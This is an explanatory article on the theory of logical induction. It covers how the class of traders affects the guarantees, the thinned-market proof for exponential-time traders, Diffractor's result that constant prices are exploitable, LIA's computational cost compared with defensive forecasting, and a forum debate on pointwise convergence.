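Traders can sometimes improve on an average without being able to compute the answer. Suppose a slow program outputs 2 on 30 per cent of all inputs, but on 60 per cent of the inputs where a faster helper program outputs 17. If traders can run the helper in time, they will buy at 30 cents whenever it outputs 17, and the price on those days must rise towards 60 cents. If the helper takes n³ steps, traders limited to n² steps cannot use it on day n, and the price may stay at 30 cents.

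Garrabrant and colleagues prove a related guarantee about bias for sentences that the theory eventually decides. If a polynomial-time trader could apply the rule used to pick the sentences, the difference between their average price and the proportion that are true comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again. If that difference converges, it converges to zero. A market that only withstands weaker traders may have persistent biases that methods that need more computation would detect.

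The phrase "again and again" is needed because the proportion of true sentences may never settle. In one of their examples, the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each cluster are all true if a certain Ackermann digit of pi is even, and all false otherwise. If the fourth cluster is true and the fifth is false, the proportion of true sentences is at least 90 per cent after the first 1,111 sentences but at most 10 per cent after the first 11,111. A market that prices every sentence at 50 cents looks badly wrong at both points, although nobody could have done better.

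A second version of the theorem covers this example. It tests the sequence only with rules that put a bounded amount of weight on the sentences between day n and some later day f(n), so they cannot put heavy weight on a thousand copies of the same unknown digit before the first bet settles. If the sequence passes these tests with frequency 50 per cent, the price tends to 50 cents. The market can also avoid bias on a sequence whose frequency never settles, provided the rule leaves long enough gaps for a polynomial-time machine to determine whether each sentence is true before the next one arrives. A class of machines with less computing time would need longer gaps.

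### Relations between sentences

A trader can profit from a relation between sentences without knowing which of them are true. The earlier program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2 gives an example. Suppose that on day n the market prices its three possible outputs for input n at 50, 40 and 30 cents. Exactly one of the three shares will pay 1 dollar, so a trader that sells one of each collects 1.20 dollars, pays out 1 dollar and keeps 20 cents. So for large n, the three prices on day n must add up to nearly 1 dollar.

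Garrabrant and colleagues extend this to every linear inequality that a polynomial-time trader can write, as long as the total size of the coefficients stays bounded. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, their prices must add up to about 3 dollars, even if the traders cannot determine which three. If one program outputs 0 whenever another fails with an error, the price of "the first program outputs 0" must be at least about as high as the price of "the second program fails." With a weaker class of traders, the guarantee would not cover relations that take too long for those traders to write, and prices would come to reflect some of them late, as with theorems.

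Conditional prices depend on the class in another way. The price of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. These conditional prices form a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added as an axiom, because a trader that could exploit them could also exploit the original market. To buy φ at a conditional price of 40 cents, it would buy one share of "φ and ψ" in the original market and sell 0.4 shares of ψ, which covers the cost. If ψ is false, neither share pays anything, and if ψ is true, the result is the same as buying φ for 40 cents.

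Adding a new axiom every day makes the translation longer, because each price symbol for day n must include the first n axioms. Even if every axiom is short, this can multiply the length of the text by n. A polynomial-time trader still runs in polynomial time after this increase, but a trader already at the limit of a class with a fixed exponent would exceed that limit.

The argument that prices become right on schedule also depends on allowing traders any polynomial running time. Suppose the price of every late sentence in a family eventually rises above 60 cents, but the market keeps pricing some of these sentences below 40 cents on the day it first has to price them. A small trader assigned to each sentence can buy it at the low price and resell it after the price rises. To exploit the market, a single trader must run all these small traders and share a budget between them. As explained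 earlier, this combined trader still runs in polynomial time, but it may fall outside a class with a fixed exponent.

### The market's own prices

A logical inductor must also price statements about its own prices. Traders can enforce the guarantees about these statements even if they can't compute the market's prices, because their formulas contain symbols that stand for those prices.

Suppose φ costs 75 cents on day n, and the statement "the price of φ on day n is above 70 cents" costs only 60. A trader can write a formula that buys the second sentence when the price of φ is above 70. The second sentence is quick to write because it contains the market's program, which has a fixed length. When the deductive process eventually confirms the price, the trader gains 40 cents. If the market kept making such errors, a trader with a budget could exploit it.

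This guarantee, which Garrabrant and colleagues call *introspection*, allows for errors close to the boundary. The trader has to use a continuous ramp, so if φ costs almost exactly 70 cents, the market may give an intermediate probability to the claim that the price is above 70 cents. This uncertain zone can narrow as quickly as the traders can write smaller numbers. On day n, a trader with n² steps can write a width with about n² decimal places, while a trader with n steps can write one with about n. A linear-time class would lose some precision, but hardly any that matters in practice.

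The same zone explains what happens in a sequence of sentences that are each true exactly if their own price is below 80 cents. The prices tend to 80 cents and get so close that no trader can reliably tell which side of 80 cents a price will fall on. The proportion of true sentences in the sequence keeps returning to about 80 per cent.

Prices must also agree with the market's expectations of its later prices. Garrabrant and colleagues express such an expectation by combining small bets. For example, a tenth of a share in each of the statements "the later price is above 0", "above 0.1" and so on up to "above 0.9" pays 60 cents if the later price is 0.6. They use n such statements on day n, so the precision improves over time.

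The two must agree because otherwise a trader could profit by arbitrage. Suppose φ costs 40 cents today and the bundle that pays its price on day f(n) costs 60. A trader buys φ, sells the bundle and has 20 cents left over. On day f(n) it resells φ for that day's price, which is what it owes on the bundle, so it keeps the 20 cents whatever that price is, apart from a small rounding error.

To do this, the trader must recognize when day f(n) arrives. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require f(n) to be later than n and computable in time polynomial in f(n). If f(n) = 2^n, the trader can easily recognize on day 1,024 that it is time to resell sentence number 10. If computing f(n) takes f(n)³ steps, a polynomial-time trader can still do it on the day. A trader limited to f(n)² steps on day f(n) would identify the date too late, and by then the resale price might have changed.

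## What happens if the traders get more than polynomial time?

Giving the traders exponential time is mostly equivalent to running the same market faster. Scott Garrabrant proved this by keeping only a logical inductor's prices from days 2^(2^n), which are days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, and renumbering them as days 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. If the deductive process is thinned in the same way, no exponential-time trader can exploit the resulting market.

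An exponential-time trader here is one that computes its strategy for day n in at most c × 2^(n^c) steps, for some constant c. The thinned deductive process reveals on day n whatever the original has revealed by day 2^(2^n). In the standard example, the theorems revealed on day 5 are those with proofs of at most 5 characters under the original process, and up to about 4.3 billion characters under the thinned one.

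### How exponential time becomes polynomial

Suppose an exponential-time trader E exploits the thinned market. A second trader, T, can then copy E in the original market:

1. On day N, T checks whether N equals 2^(2^n) for some n. If it doesn't, T makes no trade.
2. If it does, T runs E's program for day n.
3. In the formula that E's program produces, T replaces the price symbols for each day i with those for day 2^(2^i), and places the order.

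E's running time is exponential in n, but T can run E in step 2 because T's time limit is polynomial in N, which is far larger than n. E needs at most c × 2^(n^c) steps. Once n is large enough, n^c is smaller than 2^n, so E needs fewer than c × 2^(2^n) = c × N steps. The other steps also take little time, because T receives N as a row of strokes it can count, and the new day numbers have at most about log N digits.

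The table follows a trader that needs 2^(n²) steps on day n.

| Day of thinned market | Day N of original market | Steps needed | Steps divided by N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 3 | 256 | 512 | 2 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 65,536 | 1 |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 33,554,432 | 1/128 |
| 6 | about 1.8 × 10^19 | about 6.9 × 10^10 | about 1/268,000,000 |

On day 5 the trader needs 2^25 steps, and the day number N is 2^32. A limit of 2N steps would be enough for this trader on every day. A trader that needs 2^(n³) steps can need more than N steps through day 9, but it never needs more than N⁴.

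Reading the market on days N = 2^n would not work for these traders, because a trader that needs 2^(n²) steps would be taking N^n steps, which grows faster than any polynomial in N.

T's profits match E's. After day N, T owns what E owns after day n, bought at the same prices. On the days in between, T doesn't trade and the deductive process can only rule worlds out, so T's holdings can't take any new values. The plausible values of T's holdings are therefore bounded below but not above, which means T exploits the original market. Since T runs in polynomial time, the original market was not a logical inductor, which contradicts the assumption.

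### A faster clock

The thinned market posts only prices that the original also posts, so the two have the same limiting prices. They differ in how many of their own days pass before a guarantee takes effect.

An exponential-time trader can compute the digit of pi at position 2^n on day n. For large n, the thinned market must therefore price "this digit is a 7" near $1 if it is true and near $0 if it is false by its day n. When n = 30, the position is 1,073,741,824, and known methods need at least about that many steps to compute the digit. A trader limited to n² steps on day n cannot compute it before about day 33,000. A higher exponent brings that day forward, but 2^n outgrows every fixed polynomial, so for large n an ordinary logical inductor may still price the claim at about 10 cents on day n. The thinned market uses no better method, but its day 30 is a day of the original market whose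 number has more than 320 million digits.

The same proof covers other pairs of classes. For traders that take 2^(2^(n^c)) steps, one reads the market only on days 2^(2^(2^n)), so the third day of the thinned market is day 2^256 of the original, about 10^77. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for a theory able to describe computations, no computable function gives, for every theorem, a day after which a logical inductor's price stays within a given distance of 1 dollar. The thinned markets are also logical inductors, so they have no such computable deadline either.

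LIA can also produce an exponential-time inductor without thinning, by taking its traders from a list with exponential time limits and keeping the original deductive process. On day 5, that market has to withstand exponential-time traders using only five-character proofs, and Garrabrant's theorem doesn't describe it.

### Why the converse fails

If no trader in a class can exploit a market, no trader in any subset of that class can either. An exponential-time inductor is therefore also a logical inductor over the same deductive process, with all the guarantees that follow from being unexploitable by polynomial-time traders.

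The converse of the theorem is false. Even if exponential-time traders can't exploit the prices on days 2^(2^n), the prices on other days could be anything. Suppose someone takes a logical inductor, leaves the prices on days 2^(2^n) alone, and on all other days prices every sentence at 0 if the day is odd and 1 dollar if it is even. The thinned market is unchanged, so exponential-time traders still can't exploit it. But the full market's prices don't converge. Between days 65,536 and 4,294,967,296, they swing back and forth more than two billion times. A very simple trader can exploit them without risk by repeatedly buying a share of "1+1=2" for nothing on an odd day and selling it for a dollar the next day.

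### Traders with no time limit

All the classes so far have computable time limits. Without a limit, the class includes every trader whose program finishes each day, however long it takes, and every computable market is exploitable by at least one of these traders. This follows from the definition of a market and the earlier sentences that refer to their own prices.

Suppose the nth sentence is true exactly if its price on day n is below 50 cents. The continuity rule limits how a trader's formula can depend on the price, but a trader with unlimited time can first run the market's program to find the price. If the price is 47 cents, the trader writes "buy one share", which is a constant and therefore continuous. The sentence is true, so the trader gains 53 cents. If the price is 62 cents, the sentence is false, and the trader gains 62 cents by selling a share.

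The trader gains at least 50 cents on each bet, so it exploits the market if it lets each bet settle before placing the next. The argument works against any computable market, since the trader only has to wait for the market's program to finish.

Prices that no computable trader can exploit exist, but no program can compute them. Computing them requires a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. With the oracle, LIA can work from a list of all programs and treat any that would never finish as making no trade that day. The rest of the construction still works, because Garrabrant and colleagues' method of setting prices applies to any trader it is given.

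If the theory can prove or refute every sentence in a computable sequence, these prices would have to approach 0 or 1 dollar rather than an average. A computable trader can search for each proof or refutation until it finds one. For example, it can work out the digit of pi at position Ack(n, n) on day n, however long that takes. The price of "this digit is a 7" would therefore approach 0 or 1 dollar, whereas an ordinary inductor's price would be 10 cents if the digits are unpredictable to its traders.

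### Would prices jump to their final values?

In an online discussion of the method, one reader asked whether this version would be trivial. A trader with an oracle could tell at once whether any sentence was provable, refutable or neither, so the prices might reach their final values after one day.

According to the reply, traders without a time limit are still ordinary programs with no oracle, and even a trader that knew everything would not force the prices to their final values at once, because the criterion forbids only unlimited profit. If a market prices the first 1,000 theorems at 50 cents, an all-knowing trader that buys one share of each makes 500 dollars. The criterion allows this as long as the trader's total profit stays finite. No market could keep every trader from making a profit.

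A stronger answer is possible, although it wasn't part of that exchange: a market whose prices did jump in this way would be exploitable. Consider the false sentence "1 + 1 + … + 1 = 0" with 2n ones. In the standard example, every theorem revealed by day n has at most n characters, so none of them mentions this sentence, and a world in which it is true is still plausible. Suppose the market already knows better and prices the sentence at exactly 0. On day n, a trader buys

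2^n × max(0, 1 − 4^n × price)

shares of it. The trader buys only if the price is below 1/4^n, so it spends less than 1/2^n dollars that day and less than 1 dollar over all days. At a price of 0 it gets all 2^n shares free. On day 20 that is 1,048,576 shares, worth over a million dollars in a world that is still plausible. The plausible values have no upper limit, so the trader exploits the market.

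This trader runs in polynomial time, so the argument applies to every logical inductor. A market may assign high probabilities to sentences before they are proved, but it can't assign probability 1 that early to every sentence in a sequence like this one.

### The limiting prices are exploitable

Sentences that the theory neither proves nor disproves cause a similar problem. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a post by Diffractor, shows that if a market posts the same prices every day, some trader exploits it, even when those prices are the coherent ones that a logical inductor approaches.

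The proof uses an infinite string of bits about which the deductive process reveals nothing. There are 2^m sentences of the form "the first m bits are …", and exactly one is true. Their prices must add up to 1 dollar, since otherwise a trader could profit by arbitrage, so at least one sentence costs 1/2^m dollars or less.

The trader works through these sentences in order of length, one a day. Each day it sells what it bought the day before and spends up to 1 dollar on the next sentence. Because prices never change, it always gets its money back, so it never risks more than 1 dollar. By day 2,046 it has tried every string of up to 10 bits. At least one of the 10-bit sentences costs 1/1,024 of a dollar or less, so the trader can hold 1,024 shares of it. If that sentence is true, the shares are worth at least 1,023 dollars more than they cost. With 20 bits, the difference is over a million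 dollars.

The number of shares can be written as 2^m divided by the larger of 1 and 2^m × price, which is an expressible feature. Even a class much weaker than polynomial time would contain this trader, so changing the time limit wouldn't remove the problem. The logical inductor itself avoids this problem because its prices are still changing, so a trader that resells each day may get back less than it paid, and these losses can add up without limit.

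The large gains can all occur in a single world, described by a string built one bit at a time by always adding the bit that gives the string the lower price. Each bit at least halves the price, which therefore falls toward zero. No program can print this string, because a logical inductor's limiting prices stay above some positive level along any string that a program can print.

Diffractor's post concludes that the criterion may be too strict and suggests two ways to relax it. One would count a trader's unlimited gains only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability. The other would require the trader's value to grow to infinity and stay high, whereas in the world just described its value is usually −1 dollar, with occasional spikes.

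A comment on the post argues that constant prices would fail the second test too. A trader could build a list of sentences such that, for each n, the probability that the first n are all true is at most 1/2^n. For each n, it would spend 1/2^n dollars on the claim that the first n are all true, which buys at least one share. After 100 purchases the trader has spent less than 1 dollar. If every sentence on the list is true, its shares are worth at least 100 dollars, and it never needs to sell them. The comment only sketches this proof and doesn't show how to make the trades continuous.

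One commenter says they gave up on logical induction because of Diffractor's result. Abram Demski, who also works on the theory, finds the result puzzling but doesn't think it is a reason to reject the criterion. He has described a weaker criterion that constant prices can satisfy. As he recalls, a pricing method that meets the weaker criterion for *every* deductive process also meets the original one, possibly under further technical assumptions. He had not written up this result, and he credits Sam Eisenstat with most of the work on the proof.

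If that is right, relaxing the criterion admits new methods only when they are tailored to a particular deductive process. Constant prices are an example. They can be right about what a process will reveal only if somebody chose them for that process, and they can't learn from a different one. Demski therefore thinks the 2016 paper should have defined its criterion over all deductive processes.

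## What does it cost to compute prices that no trader can exploit?

LIA, the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues use to prove that logical inductors exist, finds each day's prices by trying one price list after another until one works. This search is far too slow for practical use, and most of the computation remains even when the traders are very weak. A better algorithm might be much faster, but it could not be fast enough for the traders to run it themselves.

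### How LIA sets a day's prices

LIA has three routines. The first, Budgeter, caps a trader's losses. Suppose a trader has a budget of 5 dollars and its past trades have lost 3 dollars in some plausible world, leaving it 2 dollars there. If today's order would lose 4 dollars in that world, Budgeter halves the order. It calculates this scaling factor for every plausible world and scales the order by the smallest one. Today's loss depends on prices that the market hasn't set yet, so Budgeter writes the scaling into the trader's formula. Once the trader has lost 5 dollars in any plausible world, Budgeter cancels all its later orders.

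A budget of 5 dollars does not change the trades of a trader whose losses always stay below 5 dollars. Any trader that exploits the market has bounded losses, so some budget leaves its trades unchanged.

The second routine, TradingFirm, combines many traders into one. On day n it takes the first n traders on the list, runs a copy of each with every whole-dollar budget from 1 dollar up, and multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by 1/2^(k+b). That copy can then lose at most b/2^(k+b) dollars. These limits add up to 2/2^k dollars over all budgets and 2 dollars over all traders, so the firm can never lose more than 2 dollars. There are infinitely many budgets, but the routine can compute a level above which the budget makes no difference on day n, and it adds up the weights for all budgets above that level in one step.

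If trader 3 exploits the market with a budget of 5 dollars, its weight is 1/256. When it is 1,000 dollars ahead, it contributes about 3.91 dollars to the firm. All the others together can lose at most 2 dollars, so the firm's gains have no upper limit if trader 3's gains have none.

The third routine, MarketMaker, takes the firm's formula for day n and searches for prices at which the firm gains at most 1/2^n dollars in every world, plausible or not. Over all days, these gains add up to less than 1 dollar. The firm therefore can't exploit the market, and neither can any trader on the list. (The same sums also limit what any one trader can win.)

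### The price for a single trader

The market maker's task is easy when there is one sentence and one trader. For example, a trader that buys 3 − 5p shares at a price of p dollars makes no trade at 60 cents, so the market maker can choose that price. In general, a trader that buys a − c·p shares, with c positive, makes no trade at p = a/c. If a is larger than c, the trader buys even at 1 dollar, so the market maker sets the price at 1 dollar. If a is negative, the trader sells at every price, so the market maker sets the price at 0.

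The market maker needs only an approximate price. On day 10 the firm can gain at most about a tenth of a cent, so if this were the firm's only trader, any price between about 59.95 and 60.03 cents would work.

When traders disagree, the price is a compromise. Suppose that at a price of p dollars, trader 1 buys 6 − 10p shares and trader 2 buys 3 − 10p, so they stop trading at 60 and 30 cents respectively. If their budgets don't restrict them, their total weights are 1/2 and 1/4. At 50 cents, trader 1 buys one share and trader 2 sells two. After weighting, each order is half a share, so the orders cancel and the market maker sets the price at 50 cents.

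To prove that suitable prices exist for many sentences at once, Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule that adds to each price the number of shares ordered, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1 dollar. *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* (Fletcher, 2017) explains that the rule raises a price if the trader would buy and lowers it if the trader would sell. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a *fixed point*, a price list that the rule leaves unchanged. At these prices the trader buys only at 1 dollar and sells only at 0, so it can't gain.

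Applying the rule repeatedly doesn't always lead to the fixed point. For the trader that buys 3 − 5p shares, the rule moves a price of 50 cents to 1 dollar, then alternates between 0 and 1 dollar forever. LIA instead goes through all possible lists of rational prices and tests each one.

### Where the time goes

The cost of a day depends mainly on the number of sentences the firm trades, here called m.

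| Step | Cost on day n | With weaker traders |
|---|---|---|
| Run the traders | n programs, each up to its time limit | About n² steps in all if each takes n steps |
| Apply the budgets | Up to 2^m truth assignments | Fewer sentences, but still exponential in m |
| Search for prices | About 1,000^m lists at a precision of a tenth of a cent | Fewer sentences, but still exponential in m |
| Test one price list | 2^m truth assignments in LIA, but m additions are enough | Little left to save |

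On day 100, running 100 traders for 100 steps each takes only 10,000 steps. But if each trades three sentences that no other trader does, the firm trades 300 sentences, which have about 2 × 10^90 possible truth assignments.

The last row of the table uses a shortcut that LIA doesn't use. The market maker has to consider every world, including implausible ones, so the firm does best in the world where every sentence it bought is true and every sentence it sold is false. Adding up the gains in that world gives the maximum directly.

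The budgeting routine can't use this shortcut, because it considers only plausible worlds. A trader that sells a share of a long sentence built with "and", "or" and "not" can lose money only if the sentence is true in some plausible world. Checking this is the *satisfiability problem*, and every known method for it takes exponential time in the worst case. Restricting traders to linear time doesn't remove the difficulty, because they can still write sentences like this.

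The limit of 1/2^n on the firm's daily gain is stricter than the proof requires. A limit of 1/n² would also keep the total gain finite and would need fewer digits in each price, but the number of price lists would still grow exponentially with the number of sentences.

Garrabrant and colleagues say that LIA's running time is underspecified because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers. In a forum exchange about the paper, one participant called the running time super-exponential but still primitive recursive, provided that the traders and the deductive process are also primitive recursive. A primitive recursive calculation needs only loops whose number of iterations is set before they start. This is a very loose bound that allows a tower of exponentials of any fixed height, but not growth as fast as the Ackermann function's.

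### Why the traders must not be able to compute the prices

If a program could compute a logical inductor's prices for day n in time polynomial in n, a polynomial-time trader could use the method described earlier for traders with no time limit. The trader would run the market's program to find the price of the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" and then write its order as a constant.

As before, the trader would gain at least 50 cents on each bet and would exploit the market by placing one bet at a time. This contradicts the assumption that the market is a logical inductor.

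The trader doesn't have to run the market's program. A program that takes n² steps can write at most n² binary digits, so each of its prices is a fraction with a denominator below 2^(n²). If such a price is below 50 cents, it is below by more than 1/2^(n²+1) dollars. A trader can write an order that buys one share at any price at least that far below 50 cents, sells one at 50 cents or more, and shifts continuously from buying to selling in between. The market can't post a price in that gap, so the trader wins every bet. Writing the order takes about n² steps.

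The same argument works for any other polynomial. The prices of these sentences must eventually have more digits than any polynomial-time program can write.

Garrabrant and colleagues don't state this as a theorem, but their discussion of self-referential sentences suggests it. They remark that someone with enough computing power to calculate such a sentence's price precisely can easily judge the sentence correctly.

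A weaker class of traders lowers this minimum. If traders are limited to O(n²) time, the argument shows that the market must take longer than that, but it doesn't rule out n³. For polynomial-time traders, it rules out every polynomial but not, for example, n^(log n), which grows far more slowly than LIA's running time. The argument doesn't establish whether an algorithm this fast exists.

### One event at a time

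Finding suitable prices for a single yes-or-no event takes little computation. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer showed how to do it in *Defensive forecasting* in 2005, eleven years before the logical induction paper. In their game, a sceptic announces a continuous betting rule, then a forecaster announces a probability, and then the outcome is revealed. The forecaster can always choose a probability at which the sceptic's capital doesn't grow, just as the market maker sets a price for a single trader.

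*Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) notes the similarity between logical induction and defensive forecasting. It proves that for any countable collection of gamblers, there is a forecaster that prevents all of them from turning a finite budget into an infinite profit.

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) finds the price by repeatedly halving an interval. For the trader that buys 3 − 5p shares, the first guess is 50 cents. The trader buys at that price, so the right price must be higher. The next guess is 75 cents, where the trader sells, so the right price must be lower. The ninth guess, 59.96 cents, is precise enough for the market maker on day 10. Another ten guesses would improve the precision about a thousandfold.

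To withstand many tests at once, the method keeps a running total of past errors for each test and combines the totals into a single betting rule. With d tests, computing a day's forecast takes about d steps per guess. If there are 100 tests and none gives any forecast a weight above 1/10, the average error on every test is at most 1/100 after 10,000 rounds.

Forecasts that take little computation can also be poor if the tests are too weak. Perdomo and Recht give the example of predicting whether a basketball player will make each free throw, where the only test is whether the average forecast matches the average result. Their method then forecasts with complete certainty that each shot will have the same result as the last. After 1,000 shots, the two averages differ by at most 1/1,000, so the forecasts pass the test.

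The method also needs little computation because each outcome becomes known before the next forecast. In logical induction, a bet may stay open for a very long time, so LIA can't rely on a running total of errors. It uses plausible worlds instead, which is why applying its budgets takes so much computation.

### Why many prices are harder than one

Halving an interval works for one price because the trader's order shows whether the price is too high or too low. With two prices, moving each in the direction of its order may not lead to prices at which trading stops. Let p be the price of φ and q the price of ψ, in dollars. One trader buys q − 0.5 shares of φ, and another sells p − 0.5 shares of ψ. Both stop trading only when both prices are 50 cents. If the market starts at any other prices and repeatedly moves each price by a tenth of its order, up for buying and down for selling, the prices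 circle around that point and get about 0.5 per cent further from it with every step.

Larger groups of such traders can make the market maker's task as hard as some well-known problems. A trader that buys price(φ) + price(ψ) − price(θ) shares of θ forces the market maker to price θ at the sum of the other two, or at 1 dollar if the sum exceeds that. If φ costs 30 cents and ψ costs 40, θ must cost 70. Other traders can force one price to be half of another, or to be near 0 or 1 depending on which of two prices is larger. Together the traders act like a circuit that can contain loops, and the market maker has to find prices that satisfy every trader's constraint at once.

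Computer scientists call this a *generalized circuit*. *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) cites a theorem that solving one with K nodes is *PPAD-hard*, even if each value may be wrong by 1/K³. PPAD-hard means at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, which is a pair of strategies where neither player gains by switching alone. No known method finds such an equilibrium in polynomial time. Loosening the daily limit from 1/2^n to 1/n² wouldn't make the market maker's task easy, because the circuit problem is already hard when errors of 1/K³ are allowed.

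Each trader in the circuit needs only a few symbols, so the problem can't be avoided by limiting the traders' running time, but it could be by limiting which prices they respond to. If the order for each sentence depended only on that sentence's current price, and budgets didn't depend on the other prices either, the market maker could find each price separately by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. But then traders couldn't compare two sentences' prices on the same day, as they do in arbitrage.

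This hardness applies to a market maker that must handle any firm. LIA only has to handle one particular sequence of firms, which might be easier, and another algorithm might not use fixed points. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest testing constant- and linear-time traders in a limited domain, using a standard approximation method such as gradient descent to find roughly stable prices. They leave open whether the resulting system would learn logical patterns well.

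A related result concerns calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 per cent chance. In the weak version, a forecast of 32 per cent counts partly towards a grid point at 30 and partly towards one at 40, so the tests vary continuously with the forecast. *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (Hazan and Kakade, 2012) considers forecasts over d outcomes on a grid of precision ε. It shows that if a method could make the total error small in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, every problem in PPAD would have a randomized polynomial-time solution.

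Their proof uses the forecaster to solve a game:

1. In each round, the forecaster predicts the moves of two players.
2. Each player's actual move is drawn from a smoothed best reply to what the forecaster predicted for the other.
3. If the forecasts are calibrated, the moves that follow a particular forecast match it on average.
4. The forecast is therefore close to a pair of best replies to itself, which is an approximate Nash equilibrium.

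Even very weak traders can express these tests, so this result also suggests that restricting the market to weak traders doesn't guarantee prices that are easy to compute. The result doesn't apply directly to logical inductors, which don't have to reach a given accuracy by a given time. Hazan and Kakade also add up the errors at all the grid points, whose number grows exponentially with d, while the logical induction criterion considers each trader separately.

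Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *Defensive Generation* that when errors are added up over a grid in this way, the number of rounds needed can grow as d raised to a polynomial in 1/ε. If the forecaster only has to do well on each test separately, about 1/ε² rounds are enough, even for some infinite families of tests.

### Drawing prices at random

Forecasters can also avoid exact fixed points by drawing their forecasts at random. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) shows that this method can withstand betting rules that aren't continuous. For a yes-or-no event, randomizing between two forecasts is enough.

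A trader might buy one share of "it will rain tomorrow" at any price below 50 cents and sell one at 50 cents or more. At any single price, this trader gains in one of the two outcomes, rain or no rain. But if a coin toss sets the price at either 49.9 or 50 cents, the trader's average gain is 0.05 cents whether or not it rains. If it rains, the trader gains 50.1 cents at the lower price and loses 50 at the higher. If it doesn't, the trader loses 49.9 cents at the lower price and gains 50 at the higher. A smaller gap between the prices would reduce the average gain further.

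Farina and Perdomo use random forecasts to deal with many quantities at once. They look for a probability distribution over forecasts that is safe on average, which is easier than finding a single safe forecast. With d quantities, the forecast for round t takes time polynomial in d multiplied by log t. One of their examples is daily rainfall in the 50 US states, where the tests check the average for each state and whether the forecasts capture how rain in one state correlates with rain in another.

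For a market in mathematical sentences, this approach would require changing the criterion to one that limits traders' gains on average or with high probability. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a variation of this kind, in which traders don't see the prices but receive truth values drawn at random, with the prices as probabilities.

Random prices also don't help with sentences about the prices themselves if traders can respond to the price drawn. The coin toss protects the market from bets on rain because the weather doesn't depend on the price drawn. But "my price today is below 50 cents" is true when the coin gives 49.9 cents and false when it gives 50. A trader that buys at 49.9 and sells at 50 gains at least 50 cents every time, and its order can change continuously between the two prices. If the gap is smaller, the trader can use a steeper order. A polynomial-time trader can therefore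 still exploit a polynomial-time market with random prices, provided that the deductive process eventually reveals which prices were drawn.

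## What does the guarantee say after finitely many days?

The logical induction criterion doesn't constrain a market's prices over any fixed number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if someone changes its prices on finitely many days. All the prices could be 0 for the first billion days, and the market would still satisfy the criterion. A trader can buy only finitely many shares on those days, so it can't make an unlimited profit from them.

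The guarantees about timing also set no limit on when they take effect. Under provability induction, the nth theorem's price on day n eventually stays as close to 1 dollar as we choose, but the day this begins can be arbitrarily late.

LIA shows how large N can be. It prices a sentence at 0 on any day when no trader in the firm trades it, and the proof that LIA works doesn't depend on the order of the list of traders. If the list began with 10^100 idle programs, the proof would still hold, but LIA would price every sentence, including "1+1=2", at 0 for the first 10^100 days.

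### A separate date for each trader

In an online discussion of the paper, a critic who posts as IAFF User 240 and signs as Rob argued that the criterion is too weak to pick out useful methods. The criterion rules out infinite profits, but it doesn't limit how long the market may take to correct the error that a trader is profiting from. Each trader therefore has its own date by which the market has corrected that error to within a given margin, and because there are infinitely many traders, there may be no latest date. This is *pointwise* convergence, whereas *uniform* convergence would require one date that works for every trader.

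Suppose that, for each k, the market underprices trader k's favored theorems until day 1,000k. It eventually corrects every such error, but on any given day infinitely many remain. LIA's trading firm leaves out trader k until day k, so the prices on day n take account of only the first n traders.

Rob then imagined a version of LIA that stops adding traders after some number N, far larger than any computer could count to. This version would no longer satisfy the criterion, because a trader further down the list might exploit it. But its prices would be the same as LIA's on every day that anyone could live to see. He concluded that if LIA's prices were useful in practice, it could not be because the class of traders is infinite.

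Rob compared two ways of finding where a curve crosses zero. Newton's method uses the slope of the curve to improve each guess, while the other method tries every fraction in an arbitrary order. Both eventually get as close as one likes, but only Newton's method is useful, and Rob thought LIA's list of traders was too much like the other method.

Vadim Kosoy, whose own forecasting method combines gamblers in a similar way, replied that no method could have a single date by which it has learned everything it will eventually learn. If two hypotheses make the same predictions for a million days, nobody can tell them apart before then. Bayesian inference has the same limitation, since it takes longer to learn a hypothesis that starts with a low probability. People also take longer to notice complicated patterns than simple ones.

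Kosoy also pointed out that if a market stops at N, it still withstands the first N traders. Keeping the prices of one family of theorems within a given margin of $1 requires only one trader, so the guarantee still holds if that trader is among the first N. Rob answered that the market would keep only finitely many of its infinitely many guarantees, and that we could no longer use the paper's theorems to determine which.

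Another participant argued that a common date is impossible even in principle, because traders can have facts written into their programs. Suppose a market must price the 1,000 possible values of three consecutive digits of pi, at a position too far out for it to compute. If it has no reason to favor any value, a share in each costs about a tenth of a cent. Some polynomial-time trader has the right value in its program and can multiply its money by 1,000 by buying it. There are always positions further out, so there is no day after which every trader's gains are small.

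The same participant thought that pointwise guarantees were stronger than they sound, because a single trader can do many jobs. It can watch for a growing number of patterns, try several ways of finding proofs, and check that related prices agree. The market must eventually withstand all of these jobs at once. The closure properties of polynomial time have a practical advantage here, since they let one trader combine jobs that would otherwise need many traders, each with its own date.

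### How much can each trader win?

Kosoy described a different kind of guarantee, which limits how much each trader can win without saying when. It depends on the trader's weight in the firm. He gave a formula for his own forecaster, and the other participant noted that LIA has a similar property. The paper doesn't state the limit, but it follows from the figures in its proofs. Take the copy of trader k that has a budget of b dollars:

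1. The market maker keeps the firm's total gain below 1 dollar in every world.
2. All the other copies in the firm together lose at most 2 dollars.
3. The copy therefore contributes less than 3 dollars to the firm.
4. Its weight is 1/2^(k+b), so its own gain is less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

If trader k never loses as much as b dollars, the budget doesn't affect it, and the limit applies to everything it gains from day k onwards. For trader 10 with a budget of 1 dollar, the limit is 3 × 2^11 = 6,144 dollars. (The firm also runs copies of the same trader with larger budgets. Counting them as well would halve the limit.)

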